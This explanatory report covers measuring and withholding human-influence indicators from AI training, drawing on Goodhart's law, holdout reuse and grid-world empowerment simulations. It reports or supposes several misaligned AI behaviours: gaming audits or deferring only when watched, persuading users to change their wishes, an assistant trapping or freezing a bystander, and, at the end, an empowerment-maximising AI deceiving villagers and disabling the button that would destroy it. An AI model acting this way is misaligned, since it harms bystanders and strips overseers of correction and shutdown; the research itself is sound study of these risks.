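# Keeping Measures of Human Influence Out of AI Training

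## What a human-influence indicator is and what withholding it means

A human-influence indicator measures how far outcomes depend on what people choose or want. It can describe one person, a group such as the staff of a hospital, or a whole society. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work and make decisions that used to need people, so a falling indicator might give early warning that people are losing influence over outcomes. A developer, meaning an organisation that trains AI models, could also train its models to score well on the indicator. But a model may then learn to raise the score without giving people any more influence, after which the indicator would be of little use as a warning. One possible solution is to withhold the indicator, which means keeping it away from everything that shapes the model and using it only to judge the result.

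### The argument for measuring influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They observe that all three serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so firms depend on people both as workers and as customers who spend their wages. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a similar reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

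Suppose AI does most of this work better or more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in every decision falls behind one that doesn't. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. AI also competes with people in art and companionship, and culture relies less on human participation. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Remedies in one system can also weaken another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point where people can neither command resources nor affect what happens.

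Much of this disempowerment could happen during an economic boom. In what the authors call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their part in economic decisions shrinks, and GDP would keep rising. The authors therefore want indicators of human influence for each system, such as AI's share of GDP and the complexity of legislation, along with early warnings of feedback between systems. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for checking a measurement. Their case rests on reasoning about incentives, illustrated with history, and they leave it to future work to estimate how far disempowerment has gone.

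A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. If the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want, this could improve decisions and even increase people's effective control. That seems right, though incomplete. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, similarly objects to proposals to track how much people use AI, because if everyone has AI write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question. Counting delegated tasks can't distinguish the two, so the indicator has to measure whether outcomes would have been different if people had wanted something else.

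### Empowerment, in bits

Information theory offers a quantity that comes close to this, called empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world:

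E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here s is the current state, A is the person's action, S′ is the next state, and p(a) is the probability that the person picks action a. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much learning the person's action reduces uncertainty about the next state. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a traveller can ask an assistant to book a train, book a flight, rent a car, or cancel the trip. If the assistant carries out each request, the four actions lead to four different states, and empowerment is log2(4), or 2 bits. If the assistant starts booking the train whenever the traveller asks for a flight, only three distinct outcomes are left, and empowerment falls to log2(3), about 1.58 bits. If it books the train whatever the traveller says, empowerment falls to zero. *Thermodynamic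 Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log2(N) bits and no control gives zero. Unreliable control falls in between. For example, a two-position switch that does the opposite of what the person chose one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment describes what someone could bring about, whatever they in fact do. If the traveller in the middle case picked among the four requests with equal odds, the train would come up half the time and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits. It is highest when each of the three outcomes comes up a third of the time. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example, with 100 actions of which 99 have the same effect. Equal odds give about 0.08 bits there, but the maximum is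 a full bit, because the person can always choose between the one odd action and any of the rest.

An analyst still has to make several choices before calculating a number. The analyst must decide how far ahead to look, since longer sequences of actions can reach more states, and which states count as different. Someone who lumps all forms of travel together will see only two outcomes open to the traveller, going or staying. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, measure the later state through the agent's own sensors, so an effect that the agent can't perceive adds nothing. A definition based on the state of the world also counts influence that the person never notices. Measurements are comparable only if analysts make the same choices.

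### A target or an audit reading

A developer can train an assistant to raise a number like this, as several research groups have done with simulated agents. An auditor can instead compute it afterwards, without anyone using it for training. The calculation is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether any part of the assistant's development pushes the number up.

The LessWrong post warns that formal notions of power may not be suitable for an AI to optimise. In its example, an AI hands a person a remote control for the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. If the remote has 1,024 buttons, each with a different effect, the formula gives 10 bits, five times the traveller's score with an obedient assistant. Yet the person can get what they want from the remote only by luck.

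*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which is based on how the world actually responds to actions, from subjective empowerment, which is based on what the agent believes about those responses. If someone has no idea what any button does, all 1,024 look the same to them, and their subjective empowerment is zero. Comparing the two measures is useful in an audit because a wide gap between them points to controls that people don't understand. But subjective empowerment would make a poor target, because an assistant could raise it by convincing people that the buttons do things they don't.

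Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which even a person who understands the controls perfectly can't reach any of their goals. The person has three moves and four possible goals, and the assistant chooses between two settings. In the first, the assistant puts every goal out of reach and gives the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. At each move the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so three moves allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. This allows only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits: four goals, each reached at the first, second or third move, and one history in which the person reaches none. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the first setting, and its margin over the second grows without limit as the number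 of switches and moves increases.

The authors disclose that Claude, a language model, drafted the paper's text and carried out its derivations under human direction, but a reader can check this example by hand. Its weakness is that they designed it to make empowerment fail. They also generated 50,000 random situations with no useless switches and compared empowerment with a related score, which measures how much an observer could learn from events about the person's goal. The two scores mostly ranked situations alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. They agreed on the best situation in only 57.8% of the groups of fifty, but the observer score's top choice averaged around the 98th percentile for empowerment. So maximising empowerment does little harm where every outcome is something a person might want. The harm comes from influence that nobody has a use for, which the authors think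 is abundant in ordinary surroundings. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for audits that an analyst can estimate from a deployed system's logs. It compares how often users get what they want with how often they would get it by chance, and converts the difference into a guaranteed minimum, in bits, for how much events reveal about users' goals. With four possible goals, one of which each session satisfies, a 90% success rate gives at least 1.37 bits and a 25% success rate gives zero. An assistant that reliably delivers one of the three wrong outcomes still scores about 0.42 bits, because avoiding a goal also carries information about it, so an auditor has to check the success rate too. The researchers intend the measure only for monitoring, because they hold that rewarding a system for its score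 on a measure corrupts the measure. They state this as a principle and don't test it, as their simulations score random situations and train no model.

### How a measurement gets into training

Most current AI assistants are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece and whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first fit these numbers to huge collections of text, then commonly apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers or actions, and a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward. An algorithm then shifts the adjustable numbers to make highly rewarded answers or actions more likely, whether or not the reward measures what the developer intended. The reward may come from people's ratings, a second model that predicts those ratings, or an automatic check.

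Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor is a model or program that checks this reasoning, or the model's actions or internal activity, for misbehaviour. As with an influence indicator, developers can include a monitor's output in the reward or withhold it, so much of the available evidence about withholding comes from monitors.

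Reward is the most direct of four routes by which a measurement can shape a model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that users tend to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment, so a developer that rewards user approval may be training its model towards such exchanges. The natural correction is to lower the reward whenever a classifier flags one, which makes the indicator part of training.

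The other routes are easier to overlook. One is data filtering, where a developer might score a million past conversations for user influence, discard the worst tenth, and train the next model on the rest. Another is choosing among versions, where a developer might train eight candidates in the ordinary way, audit them all, and release the one with the best reading. The last is repeated adjustment, where engineers respond to a bad audit by rewriting the assistant's instructions or changing the mix of training tasks, then audit again and repeat until the reading improves. In that case the indicator appears nowhere in the training code, but it still affects the model because the engineers use the audit results to decide what to change.

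These four routes make up the training loop, and an indicator is withheld when it stays out of all of them. Any event that lets it in is an exposure, whether a developer decides on it or a software fault feeds audit scores into the reward. Exposures differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how often training or selection favours a better score. Choosing once among eight versions applies little pressure compared with a reward that acts at every step of training.

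Strict withholding is difficult in practice because people run audits to act on the results. A developer that gets a bad reading can halt the release, tell a regulator, or look for the cause with other evidence. But if it builds a replacement and runs the same audit on it, it has begun to select on the indicator. Each use of a withheld indicator will probably leak a little information into development, so the number of uses matters. The risk also depends on the kind of indicator. A developer can easily compute a score for each conversation and train on it. Data on AI's share of national income arrive slowly and reflect the conduct of thousands of firms, so a single developer could do little to train against that measure.

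A withheld indicator may not stay valid, meaning that its score may stop tracking human influence as developers train models heavily on other things. It also may not stay withheld, because many developers, and the deployers who build models into products and may adjust them further, each decide independently what to train on.

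## Theory: why a measure loses validity when it guides selection

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the later, better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, a related claim about social indicators, holds that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the more reason they have to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors.

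These laws are rules of thumb that don't explain how an indicator fails, or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways an indicator can fail, and withholding the indicator from training works better against some than others.

### Four ways for the link to break

Suppose a developer audits several versions of an assistant by checking how often users end up with what they wanted. Some versions will score well partly because their testers happened to make easy requests. Releasing the version with the highest score therefore selects for that luck as well as for users' influence. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score.

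Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone had observed the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track. An assistant that asks for approval before important steps probably gives its user more say than one that never asks. But an assistant trained to maximise approvals might ask 300 times a day, and the user would soon click yes without reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

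In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure and breaks the connection that made it informative. For example, a doctor's signature on a treatment plan may once have meant that the doctor had weighed the case. If a hospital then requires a signature on every AI recommendation, the share of signed plans reaches 100% even if doctors never change one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, a model that learns to write longer answers gets a higher reward without giving better ones.

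In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly apocryphal, of British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, a company that received a subsidy for each decision its staff made could split one real decision into twenty trivial ones. The AI system could also be the adversary, if it deferred to people only when it recognised an audit. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure, and they advised caution in extrapolating from their results.

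Withholding an indicator from training removes the selection that causes the regressional problem and much of the extremal one. It does less against adversaries, because a company that could lose its licence after a bad audit has a reason to game the audit even if the score is never used in training.

### Choosing the best of 100

The size of the regressional effect is easy to work out in a simple case. The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate for any real indicator. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate assistants, and an audit measures how much influence each one leaves its users:

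score = true influence + error

Suppose true influence and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Influence and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, and the winner's expected true influence is only about 1.77.

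| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

True influence makes up half the winner's score however many candidates there are. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that the genuine share of the gain equals the squared correlation between the measure and the goal, which here is 0.71 squared, or about half. True influence still rises slowly with the number of candidates in this model, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that stronger optimisation doesn't help and only better measures do. A developer that selects on the indicator gives users more influence than one that picks at random.

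After selection, the developer can no longer rely on the score to measure influence. The winner's score overstates its true influence by 1.77 on average. The score is also worse at telling high-scoring candidates apart. Its correlation with true influence is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score.

Now suppose the developer picks the winner using a second measurement of influence, with an independent error of the same size, and reserves the first for the audit. The winner's expected true influence is again 1.77, but now its expected audit score is also 1.77. A single audit score can still be off by a point or so, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This is true of any selection method that is unrelated to the audit's error.

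An auditor might instead correct the inflated score. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In this example, the auditor halves the winner's score, which works for any number of candidates. But the auditor has to know how large the error is compared with the real differences between candidates, and both have to follow a bell curve.

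In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, where the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, the outcome changes from benign to weak to strong.

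A small change to the example shows how selecting from more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to anyone's influence. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates then has an expected true influence of about 0.99, slightly below the 1.09 expected if no candidate had the flaw. With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed candidate almost always scores highest. Expected true influence falls to about 0.77, so users are worse off even though the developer chose from ten times as many candidates.

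These arguments don't rule out optimising a proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation in ordinary data gives only limited evidence about what happens under optimisation, but that not every proxy becomes harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimising even a proxy with little information about the true goal can improve on present performance if the system doing so is sufficiently constrained, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a suitable proxy exists, but doesn't establish that a particular indicator is one.

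To find out which case applies to a human-influence indicator, a developer would have to train against it and compare the result with a better measure of influence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many social systems have no such outside reference point. Training on the indicator may well be benign, but nobody could easily check, and this seems to be the best theoretical reason for withholding it.

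### Repeated looks at a withheld test

Even a withheld indicator leaks a little information each time a developer acts on an audit. Held-out test sets, the data an analyst sets aside to check a model built on other data, have the same problem. The check is unbiased only if the model doesn't depend on the held-out data, and the model begins to depend on them once the analyst uses one result to decide what to try next.

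*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how quickly the damage can build up. An analyst is given a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items. The analyst knows nothing about the subject but can learn the total score of any set of answers. The analyst submits 100 sets of random answers, each of which gets about 50% right, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The analyst keeps the sets that scored above 50%, then answers each item the way most of those sets did.

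The kept sets average about 51.3%, so each answer in them is slightly more likely than chance to be right. Combining these sets by majority vote gets about 57% of the test right. Reversing every answer in the losing sets and including those in the vote raises this to about 60%, and with 400 queries instead of 100 it would reach about 69%. The analyst still gets 50% on new items, because all the feedback was about these 1,000.

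An influence audit could lose validity in the same way. Suppose it consists of 1,000 recorded situations in which the assistant should either act or ask the user first. If a developer tries 100 versions of the assistant and keeps the changes that raise the total score, some of the improvement may be specific to these situations, even if the developer never sees the answers and doesn't intend to cheat.

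The safest remedy is to collect fresh data for every question, but then 100 questions need about 100 times as much data as one. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how much less data an analyst could use. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the data needed grow only with the logarithm of their number, so 10,000 questions need twice as much data as 100. If each question can depend on earlier answers and the analyst receives exact averages, the data needed grow in proportion to the number of questions.

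Surprisingly, they found that inexact answers can remove most of this penalty. One of their algorithms can answer a number of adaptive questions nearly exponential in the size of the dataset, but it is far too slow for data with many attributes. A simpler, practical method adds independent random noise to each answer. The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions require a little over 10 times as much data.

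The noise works by providing differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record barely alters the probability of any answer. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It also keeps an analyst from fitting a model to the quirks of particular records, because the answers reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

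*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a reusable holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout calculates the average on each dataset. If the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

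A question counts against the analyst's limit only if it overfits, meaning it leads to a conclusion that fits the training data but not the held-out data. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was no pattern to find. A simulated analyst selected the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both datasets, then combined the best 500. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting model appeared to be over 63% accurate, although no model could do better than 50%. Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst still found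 a good model using Thresholdout. The data were synthetic, and the researchers used a less cautious version of the algorithm than the one they had analysed mathematically.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point, a team can see at most about 100 new scores however often it submits, which limits how much it can learn about the test. With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). The attack with random answers can push an ordinary leaderboard's error to the order of (k / n)^(1/2), which grows far faster with k.

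It is less clear how much of this happens without an attacker. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. But Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that Kaggle's final scores often reveal significant overfitting. Competitions may differ in how much teams tune their submissions to the leaderboard.

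An auditor could borrow from both designs by publishing a pass or a fail instead of a precise score. The Ladder reports improvements, but an early warning has to report declines. The auditor could therefore reverse the Ladder and publish a new figure only when the reading falls clearly below the lowest so far, and by symmetry the same error bound would apply. As a further precaution, *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends running the final evaluation only on items that have never contributed to a reported score. For an influence audit, that means keeping some situations out of every earlier audit.

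### A valid reading of falling influence

Withholding protects an indicator's validity. It does nothing by itself to keep human influence from falling. People often run these two claims together.

The example with 100 assistants can separate them. Suppose firms choose the assistant that cuts costs the most, and that cost savings have a correlation of −0.5 with users' influence and are independent of the audit's error. The winner's cost savings are expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average, so its expected true influence is −0.5 × 2.51, or about −1.25. Its expected audit score is also −1.25, so the audit is accurate on average, but people have still lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe economic pressures of this sort, and measuring influence accurately does not remove them.

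Selection can also help users while making the measurement misleading. When the developer selected on the indicator, expected influence rose by 1.77, which left users better off, but the reading rose by 3.55. A developer that withholds its only indicator gives up a possible improvement to keep its measurement valid. This trade is worth making if someone will act on the warning, or if training on the indicator might be harmful. It looks worse if nobody will act on the reading.

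With two indicators, a developer could in principle train on one and audit with the other. This is the earlier case in which the winner's influence and its audit score both averaged 1.77. The averages matched only because the two indicators' errors were independent.

### Training on something correlated

Developers already train on quantities, above all user approval, that share errors with measures of influence. Suppose that approval and a withheld indicator each equal true influence plus an error of variance 1. Suppose also that the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, because flattery improves ratings and also makes users more likely to report that they got what they wanted. A developer that picks the best of 100 assistants by approval still gets an expected true influence of 1.77. But the withheld indicator now averages 2.66 for the chosen assistant, which overstates its influence by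 0.89 even though nobody selected on that indicator.

In a worse case, approval would reflect only flattery and random noise, and all of the indicator's error would come from flattery. The indicator would then average 1.77 while influence didn't rise at all. Anthropic found that users tend to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment, which is a reason to take this case seriously, at least for indicators that rely on users' reports of their own experience.

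Manheim and Garrabrant describe another way training can weaken a withheld measure. In their example, scores on two school tests are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, students differ less in that skill, so the correlation between the tests probably falls, even if every student scores higher.

Willingness to follow requests could play the same role for AI assistants. Suppose it explains two thirds of the variation among assistants in both true influence and the indicator, and that the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The correlation between them is then 0.67. If training on approval makes assistants more alike in following requests and cuts the variance from this source to a quarter, the correlation drops to 0.33. If all assistants follow requests equally well, it drops to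 zero. People may have gained influence with every assistant, but the indicator no longer shows which assistants leave them with more.

More troublingly, training on approval can also change the people who give it. Gao and colleagues found that with enough optimisation against a model that predicts people's ratings, the predicted rating keeps rising while true performance peaks and then declines, although their "true" score came from another fixed model standing in for people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests that the easiest way for a capable system to get a high score may be to influence the people who define it. It labels this as its own inference, not as something Gao and colleagues showed.

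If the inference is right, an indicator that compares outcomes with users' wishes could fail badly. An assistant might persuade users to want whatever it can easily deliver. Outcomes would then match wishes almost perfectly, so the indicator would be high, and so would approval. A better audit would vary what users initially want, independently of the assistant, and check whether the outcome changes accordingly. Its errors would be less correlated with approval.

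### Where the assumptions fail for social indicators

The favourable results above depend on assumptions that are reasonable for a test set and much less so for a society.

The assumption of independent error is probably the least realistic. Surveys of influence depend on people whose views AI systems may have shaped, and company records depend on managers who may want to give the impression that people are in charge. If thousands of organisations use the same model, they can also share the same errors, and averaging over more of them doesn't cancel those errors out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming independence, but an auditor would still have to find out how the errors in a particular indicator arise.

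Thresholdout and the Ladder also assume that all records are independent draws from one fixed population. But society changes while people measure it, partly because of AI. Labour's share of GDP may track workers' influence reasonably well while firms need workers, but mean something different once most income comes from state payments. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues similarly that a high score on a fixed sample can't show how an AI system will perform when conditions shift. Statisticians also can't draw a fresh sample of last year's economy, and a national indicator may provide only one new data point a year.

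Finally, someone has to control access to the test and count how often people consult it. Thresholdout has a budget for this reason, and the simplest form of the Ladder assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds many accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. No one can count the queries to a published national statistic. Any firm or government can read the statistic and adjust its conduct, and competition among firms can select for whatever raises the statistic even if nobody reads it.

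An audit of a single deployed assistant comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The auditor can limit who sees the scores, count the audits, and draw new conversations each time, although users' habits will still drift. Independent error is still the hardest condition to meet, because the developer is almost certainly training on approval or something like it.

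## Simulations of AI trained to raise human empowerment

Instead of withholding measures of human influence from training, some researchers propose training an assistant to increase a person's influence. An assistant usually has to work out what someone wants before it can help, and *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites earlier research showing that pursuing even a slightly wrong guess can lead to unsafe behaviour. An assistant can avoid guessing by widening the person's options. If someone with full hands walks towards a closed door, opening it helps them whether they want to go to the kitchen or the garden.

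### Helping without knowing the goal

The approach goes back at least to *AvE* (2020), in which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues rewarded an assistant for a quick substitute for empowerment. The assistant estimates where the person would end up after a series of random moves, and its reward is the variance of those end points. But the variance includes variety the person doesn't control, so an assistant that pushed someone about at random might also score well. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues stayed closer to the information measure by approximating how much a person's actions determine later states. Yang and colleagues report that both methods produced helpful assistants, but that neither group measured the effect on anyone except the user.

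Empowerment is hard to calculate for language models because text can continue in so many ways. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a shortcut, called Empower, for assistants that help people write code. It starts from text that people have already written. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four lines have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 40%. The first three lines have a combined probability of about 65%, and adding the fourth would lower it to about 26%. The assistant therefore learns to write three lines and leave the fourth, which involves the real decision, to the programmer.

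The paper argues that, under certain assumptions, this approximates an upper bound on the completion's empowerment, so the assistant takes over only text in which the person had little influence to lose. The measure affects training through the choice of data, not through a reward. The method also assumes that people don't mind giving up predictable choices. A programmer who would have preferred an unusual design might accept the usual one because it is already on the screen, and an audit that also relied on predictability would miss this.

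*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate AI agents rather than train them, but it measures how much an agent steers later events, as a proxy for the agent's capability. An agent could score well whether or not its user had any influence.

### What happened to the bystander

Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that serves one person in a space that someone else also uses. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are simple programs that plan a route to a goal square, and each earns a reward for reaching it. In some layouts they must touch a key first. They can stand on the goal square together, and neither one's reward affects the other's, so their goals don't conflict. The assistant isn't given either goal and learns only from a score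 for the user's influence.

The four main layouts differ in what the assistant can do. In one, it walks around the grid and can push or pull the boxes next to it. In another, it can only push, so it may be unable to undo a change. In a third, it has no body and can move any box. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

To measure the bystander's loss, the researchers estimated the bystander's empowerment in the same way as the user's. They simulated many sequences of random moves and calculated how much knowing a person's actions helps predict where that person ends up. They also recorded how much reward each person earned. The assistant's training used neither of the bystander's figures, so both were withheld in the sense used here. The researchers then compared the figures with those obtained when the assistant had a random objective.

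The bystander lost empowerment in all four layouts, both with the empowerment score and with three simpler scores, one of them the variance from *AvE*. The loss was statistically significant each time. In the layout with pushing and pulling, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or pulled the box back afterwards. In the layout with freezing, nobody rewarded the assistant for freezing the bystander, but it did so more and more often as training went on, probably because a frozen bystander gets in the user's way less.

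The researchers then generated 110 versions of the first layout by moving the key and the goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into place. The loss also occurred when the user and the bystander had different goals, so a conflict over the same goal can't explain it.

A later revision of the paper gives a sufficient condition for this kind of loss. Suppose the assistant blocks the hallway two more times, on average, than a reference assistant would, and each block reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits. If the other differences in its behavior restore at most 0.3 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.7 bits worse off than with the reference assistant. An assistant trained to increase the user's influence will tend to cause such losses when it controls a bottleneck and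 can raise the user's score by closing it.

The rate of 106 cases out of 110 doesn't indicate how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers designed the original layout by hand, with a hallway that only one person could use at a time, and they started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. But bottlenecks are common outside grids. An assistant that reserves every early scanner slot for one doctor gives that doctor more options and the rest of the ward fewer, yet an audit of the doctor's influence alone would show an improvement.

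The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers had expected this to solve only part of the problem. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned significantly more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only them. The researchers consider this a serious drawback because the assistant's job was to help the user. They add that the method may be impractical with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

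### Power as the ability to reach many goals

A sum also treats 8 bits for one person and none for another as equal to 4 bits each. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that avoids this, and they begin by replacing empowerment itself. They define a person's power as the capability to attain many possible goals, whichever goals the person happens to have:

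I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

Here C(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g if they try, reduced for any delay, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably, and the authors favour a value of 2. A traveller who is certain to succeed at whichever of four trips they try has 2 bits, the same as their empowerment. If each trip succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the traveller has zero bits.

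Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for people's mistakes. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other button. With 19 buttons, they press the right one about 53% of the time, which gives about 2.4 bits, the highest score for any number of buttons. The remote control with 1,024 buttons has an empowerment of 10 bits but scores about −1.4 bits on this measure, because the person almost never finds the right button. An AI that maximises this measure would therefore offer people a manageable number of options.

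It would also ask people to confirm their orders. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person chooses between two actions and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want, after a small discount for delay, is about 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly because of the extra wait. An AI that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, since the formula doesn't account for human error.

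The measure depends heavily on which goals the analyst includes. A list of goals that people might plausibly have would exclude the settings of useless switches like those in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example. But Heitzig and Potham worry that such a list could be wrong or open to manipulation, and suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal as an alternative. Each setting of the useless switches would then be a goal, and the problem would return.

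To combine people, the authors use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has the least power:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. When ξ is 1, two people with 4 bits each have a combined power of 3 bits, while 8 bits for one and none for the other comes to just under zero. At the same setting, if everyone starts with one bit and one person loses theirs, no gain to a single other person can make up for the loss. When ξ is 3, even gains to seven others can't make up for it. The paper combines power at different times in a similar way, so a period of very low power weighs heavily even if people later have plenty, though power in the distant future counts for less than power now. It also penalises uncertainty about how much power people will have.

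### Side effects the designers expect

Heitzig and Potham expect some uncomfortable behaviour from an AI with this objective. It might give people false beliefs about each other when true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. For example, it might tell everyone in a fishing village that the others are respecting the catch limit when some are not. It might also gain more power for itself than for people if it does research and only an AI can understand and use some of the findings.

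The AI could also resist being switched off. In one worked example, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the chance of the person pressing pause is below about one in 11 at each step, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, unless the chance of anyone pressing that button is negligible. Pausing the AI reduces the person's power temporarily, whereas destroying it reduces that power permanently.

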